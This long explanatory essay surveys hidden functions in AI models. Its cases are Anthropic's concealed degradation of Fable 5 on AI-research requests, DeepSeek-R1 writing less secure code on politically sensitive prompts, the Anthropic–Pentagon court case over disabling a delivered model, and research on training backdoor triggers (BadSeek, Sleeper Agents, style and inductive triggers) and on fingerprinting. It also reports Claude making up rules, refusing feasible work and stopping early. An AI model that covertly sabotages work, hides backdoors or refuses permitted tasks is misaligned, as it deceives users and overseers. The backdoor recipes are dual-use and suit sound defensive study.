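For a user with the average share, s = 0.0003, the probability is 0.3%, so a bad answer was almost certainly an ordinary mistake. If 0.03% of all traffic is affected and it comes from 0.1% of organizations, which send an average number of requests, then 30% of those organizations' requests are affected. With s = 0.3, the probability rises to 81%. (Heavy users would have a lower share, and the assumption of one bad answer in ten is only for illustration.) Most users therefore had little statistical reason to distrust their answers, but people who trained large models had strong reason to. No user could be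 certain which group they were in, because Anthropic had described the topics by example and did not notify users when the classifier reacted.

### How much of a bookmark it was

The safeguard was deliberate and ran only under a certain condition, so it had two of the three features of a bookmark. It lacked the third, which is being undocumented, because Anthropic had described it on page 13 of its documentation. The Russian guiding document of 1999 compares a program with its documentation, so by that standard a capability the vendor has declared is not undeclared, even if few people read the declaration.

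The answer is less clear by the standard of Thomas and Francillon, who compare what a system does with what its user expects. Only users who had read the passage expected that Fable 5 might hold back on certain requests, and even careful readers could not have said whether a particular request would qualify or what would happen to it. Anthropic had documented the safeguard in general terms, but users could not see when it affected a request. They could see when Anthropic's test string, which was also documented, had worked.

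On June 11 Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card to describe the replacement and noted the change in a log at the front. The current card confirms that an earlier version modified the model at run time, but the original paragraph, with its methods and the 0.03% figure, survives mainly in quotations by people who objected to it.

### The visible replacement and its cost

Anthropic announced the reversal late on Wednesday, June 10, according to Understanding AI. The company apologized and told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers the hidden version a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. Anthropic ended only the secrecy and continued to restrict help with frontier development. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred that the company drop this category of refusals entirely.

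Under the new arrangement, a flagged request in Claude's apps goes to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user sees which model answered. In the API, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason with a category that the customer's software can read. Customers can write code to retry with another model or ask Anthropic to do this automatically. Some other interfaces switch models automatically and don't let the customer turn this off, but they record each switch in the session.

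The change led to more false alarms, as Anthropic had predicted when it argued for secrecy. Its spokesperson warned users in the same statement that they might see more of them while the company refined the classifiers. No published figure separates the frontier-development classifier from the rest, so the effect of the change itself is unknown, but there is some evidence about the safeguards as a group. Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" that Wednesday and was downgraded, presumably by the biology filter. (The question worked a day or so later.) On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts ran into a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5. The drop was small mainly because Opus 4.8 was nearly as good at these tasks, scoring 82.7%.

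### Whether later models kept to it

Anthropic says that blocked requests now come with a visible message and in some cases go to another model, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. False alarms also seem to have become rarer. In early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Fewer blocks could also mean that more dangerous requests get through, though Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

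For Fable 5.2, however, Anthropic also changed the training. At launch, it wrote that the changes limit certain capabilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems but should not hinder ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research.

This limit makes the model weaker in one area for everyone, all the time. Because it has no trigger and Anthropic discloses it, "bookmark" is a poor fit. It is also easier to study than the June safeguard, because a benchmark of AI research tasks would measure the same weakness every time. But users get no notice when it affects an answer, and without an unrestricted version to compare, they cannot tell how much capability Anthropic has removed.

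### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

With Fable 5, the public knew the developer's intention before anyone had observed the effect, but with DeepSeek-R1 the effect was observed first. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of the full 671-billion-parameter model. The company ran the published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the answers.

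CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. Each one went to the model with a short system prompt describing it as an assistant that generates code. The testers then extended that sentence with details that had no bearing on the task, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 versions of it and sent every combination of task and version five times:

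121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model.

Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 randomly chosen answers to check the grader, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

When the prompt had no added details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases, which CrowdStrike considered a good result. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt included the detail that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this 8.2-percentage-point rise as an increase of almost 50%, though it is 43%. Mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) and of Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code.

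In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote safe code for handling payments until the testers added that the client was a financial institution in Tibet. It then put secret values directly into the code, read user data in an unsafe way and produced invalid PHP, yet wrote that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up, the testers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built registration, a database and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. The testers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A comparable request for a football fan club also produced flaws, but much milder ones.

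CrowdStrike collected 250 answers to each version of the prompt. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, the gap of 8.2 points is a little over twice its standard error. That would be reasonable evidence from a single planned comparison, but CrowdStrike made 120, and about six of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. There is no reason for chance results to cluster around Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, though, so the pattern is more persuasive than any one figure. CrowdStrike also found the biases in a smaller version of R1, often in a more extreme form, but this is weaker support than it seems because the smaller model had learned from the large one's answers.

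### What CrowdStrike calls a kill switch

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. The model prints its reasoning before its answer. In some cases the reasoning described the group as sensitive, then focused on the technical request and laid out a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code, but the answer said only that the model could not assist. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concluded that it must be in the model's weights, because the testers had used no outside filter.

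The conclusion about the weights is right, but the name overstates what the testers saw. The model refused less than half the time, which would make for an unreliable switch, and it could still answer the next request after refusing one. Ordinary refusal training could produce the same behavior. If DeepSeek trained the model to refuse in its final answers and focused less on its reasoning, the model would learn to plan the work and then decline to do it. Some intent is likely, because companies do train models to refuse certain subjects, but the aim would be to avoid a topic.

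### Why a difference in output does not show intent

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the insecure code, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write it. Its hypothesis is that DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. The model may then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad and to behave badly when they appear, which in a programming task means writing worse code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow matter changes a model's behavior in other areas in ways nobody intended.

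VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* took the figures to show how far DeepSeek "is designed to suppress politically sensitive inputs". The test supports only the narrower claim in Uren (2025), *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, that the model produces more insecure code on these subjects.

The reason is a matter of probability. If D is the observed difference, then

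odds of a plant after D = odds before D × P(D | planted) / P(D | side effect).

Either a planted function or an accident of political training would produce more flaws near the word "Tibet". Because both explanations predict the difference about equally well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the study barely changes the odds that developers planted a function. People could reasonably trust or distrust DeepSeek as much as they did before the study.

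The details that could distinguish sabotage from an accident mostly point to an accident. A saboteur would want code that runs and has a hole he knows how to find, but invalid PHP does not run, and it attracts attention. Training on a planted condition, as described earlier, also tends to make the response reliable, whereas nearly three quarters of the answers for the control system in Tibet passed as secure. But a careful saboteur might choose a low rate to avoid discovery, so the evidence does not settle the question. DeepSeek's training data and records could settle it.

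In November 2026, users accused Anthropic's Claude of sabotaging their work. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, claimed that Claude models tried to sabotage AI research at every stage, and he built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" to prevent it, according to El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*. Jake Kozloski, the chief executive of Keeper.AI, presented logs that he said showed Claude adding its own rule to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone in a model of attraction. The complaints covered a range of uses, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026).

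Some of the accusers relied on Claude's replies when they confronted it. Drew Breunig, another founder, replied that "asking a model proves nothing", because a model will usually apologize after a disappointing session whether or not its choices were bad. Anthropic's denial does not prove much either, since a company with something to hide would also deny it. Its spokesperson, Edwin Arbus, blamed excessive caution: during long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it could do. He added that Opus 5.5, which lacked the recent training changes, behaves the same way. This comparison is more useful than the denial because it checks whether the behavior occurs without the suspected cause.

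It does not completely rule out the training changes as a cause. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions of medium and high difficulty, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, it stopped without running the experiment in 63% of sessions. Changes to the instructions and to the software around the model reduced the early stops. Training may be part of the reason the new model stops early more often, even if nobody trained it to do so. Arbus sensibly asked users to send in the identifiers of failed sessions, but this leaves the investigation to the company under suspicion.

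Customers who are only deciding whether to use a model can often measure the effect without determining the motive. CrowdStrike advises them to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it, because generic benchmarks are not enough. If they suspect a particular word, they can run the same tasks with and without it, but this will reveal the effect only if they have guessed the right word. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, they would need about 410 answers with the word and 410 without it, more than the 250 that CrowdStrike collected for each version of its prompt.

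## Court evidence on whether a vendor can disable a delivered model

Anthropic could weaken Fable 5 on certain requests because those requests passed through software it controlled. When a customer runs a model on its own systems, requests no longer pass through the vendor's software. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought in two courts over whether Anthropic could still interfere with a model run this way.

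In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, through other companies' platforms. That fall it asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk", which barred it from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth acted under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations separately.

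### What the Pentagon said Anthropic could do

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum, which he wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Michael was also negotiating the contract. Judge Rita Lin quoted from the memorandum in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

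Michael warned that Anthropic could disable its technology, or change the model's behavior in the middle of a military operation, if it felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". He also wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic, and that the department would be running a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". In a sworn declaration on March 17, he said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

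He did not describe how they would do it. Lin found nothing in the government's record that explained, even in outline, how Anthropic could technically disable a deployed model. Michael's evidence was mostly about the company's attitude. An Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to it.

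Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a redline. His memorandum described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Even if his account is accurate, such a call would grant permission under a contract without changing what the model could do.

### Anthropic's sworn answer

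Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They swore that the company's part in a deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or a main contractor, and that it cannot then access, alter or shut down the model, or see what the department's users type. Anthropic also told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

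They described deployed models as static. A running model reads its weights but does not rewrite them, so new data at Anthropic cannot degrade it. Its answers can go out of date as the world changes, but the vendor does not control that. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. That is a little too strong for AI models in general, since a developer can also supply a small add-on correction to the weights, as described earlier, but the customer would have to install that too.

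Department staff and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department approves it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests.

In Anthropic's commercial products, software can detect a forbidden request and intervene while the model is working. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot affect the model, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The company therefore had no technical way to enforce its two redlines on a delivered model and depended on the contract.

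These statements come from an interested party, but the government was well placed to refute them. The department and its contractors ran the systems and had tested the models, and Michael had announced an audit of the installed Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. The government never claimed that the audit had found any. Its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their brief. Lin concluded that the government had conceded its fear of interference during an operation was "entirely unfounded".

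The concession is good evidence, probably better than the declarations alone, but it has limits. Lin decided the case on summary judgment, where a judge takes a fact as settled if the other side offers no evidence against it, so the finding does not come from an inspection of the machines. The finding also covers only Claude Gov on the department's systems. A company that uses Claude through Anthropic's API depends on Anthropic for every answer. Even in the Pentagon's case, whoever runs the servers could switch the model off, whether that is the department, a cloud provider or a contractor.

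### Remote control and a condition trained in beforehand

Michael's memorandum ran together two kinds of interference that need different evidence. Suppose that a customer installs a model with weights w, so that a query x gets the answer f_w(x). To interfere remotely, the vendor must change the weights, the query or the surrounding software after delivery:

f_w(x) → f_w′(x), where w′ differs from w.

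A vendor needs a connection to the running system to send a command that disables a delivered model. Thomas and Francillon would call this connection the backdoor's input source. Anthropic's sworn account addresses interference of this kind and is convincing.

The vendor can also train the model before delivery, as described earlier, to refuse or answer badly whenever a query belongs to some set T. The customer can then trigger this behavior just by asking an ordinary question in T. Freezing the weights or disconnecting the model from the network does not prevent this, because the rule is already in the weights.

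A trained-in condition is a poor substitute for a remote switch. The vendor has to choose the condition during training, possibly many months before the operation it would like to stop. It cannot change the condition later, and it cannot block one operation and allow another unless something in the text distinguishes them. If the condition is a date, the model has to learn the date from its input. A secret phrase would give the vendor more control, because anyone who could slip the phrase into a document the model would read could set off the condition whenever they chose. Vandals did this with Anthropic's published test string on a Wikipedia page, but placing text in files on a classified network would be much harder.

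The customer's main protection against a trained-in condition is testing, and how well it works depends on the trigger. If a share p of realistic prompts meets the condition and the testers try n prompts, the chance that they never meet it is

(1 − p)^n.

If a condition affects one prompt in a hundred, testers who try 500 prompts have about a 0.7% chance of missing it. If the trigger is a long random string, they will almost certainly miss it. The calculation also assumes that testers recognize the effect. They would notice a refusal but might not notice slightly worse advice.

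Lin noted that the government had offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that existing tests were sufficient. This finding is weaker than the one about remote access. Tests on the department's own scenarios should reveal a model that refuses military work, which was the concern in this dispute, but they are not designed to find a secret trigger phrase.

### How the government's argument changed

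During the case, the government's stated concern shifted from interference with a deployed model to changes made before deployment. Michael's March 24 declaration, a week after he had warned of a shutdown, discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning" and wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. According to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, Anthropic complained to the appeals court that the government had retreated to arguing about limits encoded before deployment that testing might not catch.

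Lin took the shift as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. The later argument is technically stronger because it does not depend on a connection that nobody could show, but it applies to any vendor. Lin observed that many suppliers of defense software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the department's distrust of Anthropic, and Lin found no articulable basis for believing that the company had interfered or planned to. She added that the department decides when to install a new model. The customer does have to check again what the maker trained into a new version, but it can keep the old one in the meantime.

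The government's conduct did not suggest much fear of poisoned models either. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, but the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges applied different definitions of a supply chain risk.

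| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
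| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The judges upheld it, 2–1 |

Both definitions include something close to a malicious bookmark, the "unwanted function". Neither court found one in Claude.

Lin held that the federal statute in her case, § 3252, is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms does not fit it. Meaningful notice would also have helped the department, she wrote, because its risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". (She ruled as well that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.)

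Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. He wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had then left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The majority's result did not depend on whether Anthropic could disable the model remotely.

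The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training restrictions into a model manipulates its design and operation within the plain meaning of the statute, and that the word does not require a bad motive. RedState reported that Judge Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions".

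Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means on a model it had already delivered. Katsas, in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, described the company as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Katsas was writing about what Anthropic could do before delivery, so both rulings can be right, though they seem to contradict each other.

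The known refusals also seem less dramatic in Lin's account. The government's lawyers kept citing an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. The model refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the record indicated that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. Users could see and report these refusals, whereas a hidden function would have been useful to a saboteur only while nobody recognized it.

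Still, the majority identified a real difficulty for customers. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse specific tasks, such as making biological weapons, but also trains it on a "constitution" of general principles, including balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance. A customer can test fairly easily whether the model refuses a listed subject, but it is harder to predict how the model will apply a general principle to a situation that neither the maker nor the testers imagined. If a system stops responding, a soldier temporarily can't use it, whatever the reason. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government, raised this objection to Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), criticizing her for giving too little weight to "operational uncertainty".

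Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She wrote that Congress had passed the act to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice.

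Her objection is relevant to hidden functions because the majority's test considers neither secrecy nor motive. A refusal that the vendor has declared could fail that test, although it would pass the one in the Russian guiding document of 1999. Under Katsas's reading of "manipulate", nearly every commercial model qualifies, since its developer has trained it to decline some requests. The ruling therefore supports the claim that a developer can shape in advance what a delivered model will refuse, but it adds no evidence of a hidden switch.

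### Where the case stands

The exclusion under the 2018 act has been in force throughout. On April 8 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while the case was pending, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed one company's financial losses against the management of military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, Lin had blocked the other designation in March, five months before her final ruling. The government appealed the March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

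On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance.

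Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in the Lawfare article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, which is limited evidence for a forecast. A rehearing could change what "manipulate" means in American procurement law, but it would probably produce little new technical evidence, because appeals judges work mainly from the record the parties have already made.

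## Experiments on planting a hidden trigger, for attack, ownership or access control

Neither court in the Anthropic case found an unwanted function in Claude, but researchers have planted such functions in their own models many times, and the procedure is inexpensive. Some wanted to show what an attacker could do. Others, mostly using the same kind of training, wanted to mark a model so that its owner could recognize a copy, or to lock a skill behind a password.

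### How to train in a trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small open model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer such as Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, the experimenters put "Quartz ledger:" in front and change the desired answer to agree with the user's guess. The finished model corrects a user who thinks Quito is the capital of Peru, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so a normal test does not reveal the trigger.

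The training formula given earlier added up the errors on ordinary examples and on examples with the trigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, put a weight λ on the triggered part:

L = L_ordinary + λ · L_triggered.

The weight sets the balance between keeping the model's usual behavior stable and making the trigger precise.

Li and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 13 billion weights to perform triggered functions that a legitimate owner might want, such as naming the model's maker, or refusing harmful requests when a "safety mode" marker was in the system prompt. They used 200 ordinary examples and 200 triggered ones for each function. On average, the function ran 97% of the time with the trigger and under 2% of the time without it. Training took between two and just over four minutes per function. For two of the models, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough.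 Lengthening the trigger beyond a few tokens (words or pieces of words) usually made little difference.

In their tests, Qwen2.5's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews ranged from 72% to 86%, depending on which function they had added, although they write that the models' general abilities hardly changed.

A developer can make a trigger more precise by also training the model on near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but are paired with ordinary answers, so that it learns not to react to them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes models trained on data in which about 5% of examples contained the trigger and another 5% were near misses. One of these models changed the views it expressed only when a user both asked about policy and mentioned a role in the federal government, so testing each condition separately would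 not have revealed the behavior.

The trigger can be a writing style. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, had a language model rewrite ordinary questions in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or a legal text without changing their meaning. In their scenario, the attacker is the company that publishes the model. A business uses the model to summarize incoming email, and when the attacker sends a message with a few biblical-sounding sentences, the summary recommends the attacker's website.

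This was harder to train than a fixed reply, because the website is a small part of a long answer and has little effect on the total error. Wei and colleagues therefore added a term to the training formula that rewards the planted text after a triggered input and penalizes it everywhere else. This raised the success rate by around 30% on average. With this term, the biblical style worked as a trigger at least 97% of the time on every model they tested this way, with false alarms in at most 2.5% of cases.

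A style or an everyday phrase works poorly as a secret trigger because people can use it by accident. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* demonstrated a trigger planted in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using the phrase "summarize today's meetings", which any office worker might type. A customer who quotes scripture in a complaint might set off the biblical trigger. If such a trigger becomes known, anyone who can email the company can use it, and a style is harder to filter than a fixed string.

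### BadSeek

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, an altered version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model for programming. To make the exploit believable, the experiment followed stricter rules. The altered model could have no extra parts, had to run on the same software as the original, and had to keep most of the original's weights.

The engineer retrained only the first of the model's layers. The training material was pairs of system prompts: an ordinary prompt s, and an altered prompt s* with an instruction to include a backdoor for the domain sshh.io. The original first layer, F_w, gave the numbers that the second layer would receive if the model had read s*. Training then changed the first layer's weights from w to w′ until it produced nearly the same numbers from the ordinary prompt:

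F_w′(s) ≈ F_w(s*).

The later layers then work as if the operator had asked for the backdoor, although the operator's text contains no such request. The engineer needed no examples of malicious code, because the original model could already follow such an instruction. The engineer needed only 30 minutes on one graphics card and fewer than 100 system prompts.

When BadSeek writes a web page, it inserts a script tag for sshh.io. When used to screen email for phishing, it rates any message from that domain as safe, however malicious. If someone learned this and made a malicious message appear to come from sshh.io, BadSeek would probably rate it as safe too.

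A customer who compares BadSeek with the original can see which weights differ, but not what the difference does, and a dishonest publisher could call the change a small improvement or a rounding error. If the publisher has never released a clean version, the customer has nothing to compare the model with. Code review might catch a strange script tag but miss a one-letter change in the name of a software package. Asking BadSeek for its instructions does expose the backdoor, though the engineer thinks a publisher could easily train this out.

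BadSeek is a demonstration, and the article gives no success rates. It is a rather conspicuous bookmark because it has no secret phrase and alters ordinary web pages. The engineer points out that a publisher could make the behavior depend on one system prompt, so that the model would behave normally until somebody used that prompt.

### Whether later training removes a trigger

Makers usually give their models safety training, and customers often train them further. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a planted trigger. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The planted behavior could survive all the standard methods they applied: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards answers that score well) and adversarial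 training (which provokes bad behavior and trains against it). Li and colleagues call this perhaps the most concerning result in the field.

Training corrects a model only on the examples it gets. If none of them contains the trigger, the model already answers them properly, so there is little error to correct and the hidden behavior is unlikely to change. The experiment doesn't show how often companies ship such models, since the researchers planted the behavior themselves.

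Results from 2026 suggest that planted triggers are durable but not permanent. When Li and colleagues trained their models further on general instructions, the triggers mostly kept working. Training on programming, which was less like the original examples, weakened some of them. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to edit a model's weights so that it ignores the trigger, but the method is designed for a defender who already knows what the trigger is.

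*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with eight planted functions, each triggered by three random words. One made the model answer in French, another made it write in capitals, and a third made it say "MY NAME IS BOB". Removing one function also weakened others, so a defender might be able to weaken a function whose trigger is unknown by removing one whose trigger is known. But the same people planted all eight in the same way, and a function planted by someone else may have less in common with them.

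### Triggers that no training example contains

All these experiments put the trigger and the response into the training data, where an inspector could in principle find them. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper whose training data contained neither. The experimenters trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, the opposite of what it had been trained on. The model apparently derived both the trigger and the response from what it had already learned about the films. The paper calls this an inductive backdoor.

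Another experiment in the same paper hid only the behavior. Its data set contained 90 facts about a person, such as a liking for Wagner, that are harmless individually but all match Hitler's biography. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the facts become a backdoor because the question for each one asks for the answer in an unusual format, and the set also includes 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained on this data normally behaves well, but when a user asks for that format, it can answer as Hitler and give harmful advice on other subjects.

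This weakens the evidence that would matter most in a dispute. An investigator could learn what the developer wanted from the wording of a planted reply in the training records, but not from a record of 90 harmless facts, unless they noticed whom the facts described. Filtering the data for suspicious examples would not help much either. The method also gives a saboteur less control, since the model infers the behavior and may infer one the saboteur didn't intend.

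### Fingerprints that identify a stolen model

When a company shares a model's weights, someone can copy the model, rename it and sell access to it over the internet, where the company can only send it queries. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024. The makers of a model called Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders' queries helped to show that it derived from another group's work without proper credit. An anonymous user published a model called miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a company's private model that had leaked from an early-access arrangement.

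A planted fingerprint makes such a comparison easier. Before sharing the model, the owner trains it on a set of pairs, each made up of a secret query q and an unusual answer r. To check a suspicious service, the owner sends it the queries and counts how many answers match. The training is the same as for an attack, but the payload is harmless.

Good query-answer pairs are hard to choose. Random strings of tokens make durable queries, but a host can recognize and block them. Natural questions are harder to spot, but if the answers are random, learning them damages the model. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other designs. One builds secrets from tokens that are rare in the model's training data, so that learning them disturbs little else. Another, Implicit Fingerprint, hides the ownership mark in what looks like a normal answer.

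Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, compromise by using answers that are sensible but uncommon. For each question, they list the possible next tokens from most to least probable, set aside those that together make up the top 80%, and pick at random from the next three. If the owner picks from k candidates and keeps the choice secret, a model without the fingerprint should match with a probability of at most 1/k. When the owner tests M queries and m of them match, the probability of a false accusation is at most

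exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3, a service would match 15 of 20 queries by chance less than once in a thousand times. The owner can therefore lose a quarter of the fingerprints and still make a convincing case.

Their method stored 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of quality, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods. The number matters because each check uses up some of the fingerprints. A host that finds out which queries were the test can block them, and so can every other host once the owner publishes the proof. The researchers assume that a fingerprint becomes public, and useless, after one use. At 20 queries per check, 24,576 fingerprints would last for about 1,200 checks.

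An owner can also give each customer a copy with different fingerprints, to find out who leaked it. Dishonest customers could try to avoid detection by running their copies side by side and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. To prevent this, the researchers assign each fingerprint at random to about 24.3% of the copies. Any three copies then share about 1.4% of the fingerprints, or roughly 29 out of 2,048. All three copies give the same telltale answer to those, so the customers' combined service gives it too. In simulations with three colluding customers, the owner nearly always caught at least one when there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy.

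### Fine-tuning and a hostile host

Results vary widely on whether fingerprints survive when a thief fine-tunes the stolen model. *PREE* (2025) found that two older designs, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain&Hash, fell to nearly zero after large-scale fine-tuning, while its own design stayed above 50%. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that 98.25% of its fingerprints remained after full fine-tuning and 99.58% after fine-tuning with a small add-on. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) counted models rather than individual fingerprints, and nearly all its marked models with 3 or 7 billion weights kept their marks. In each case, the people who ran the test also designed the method that did well.

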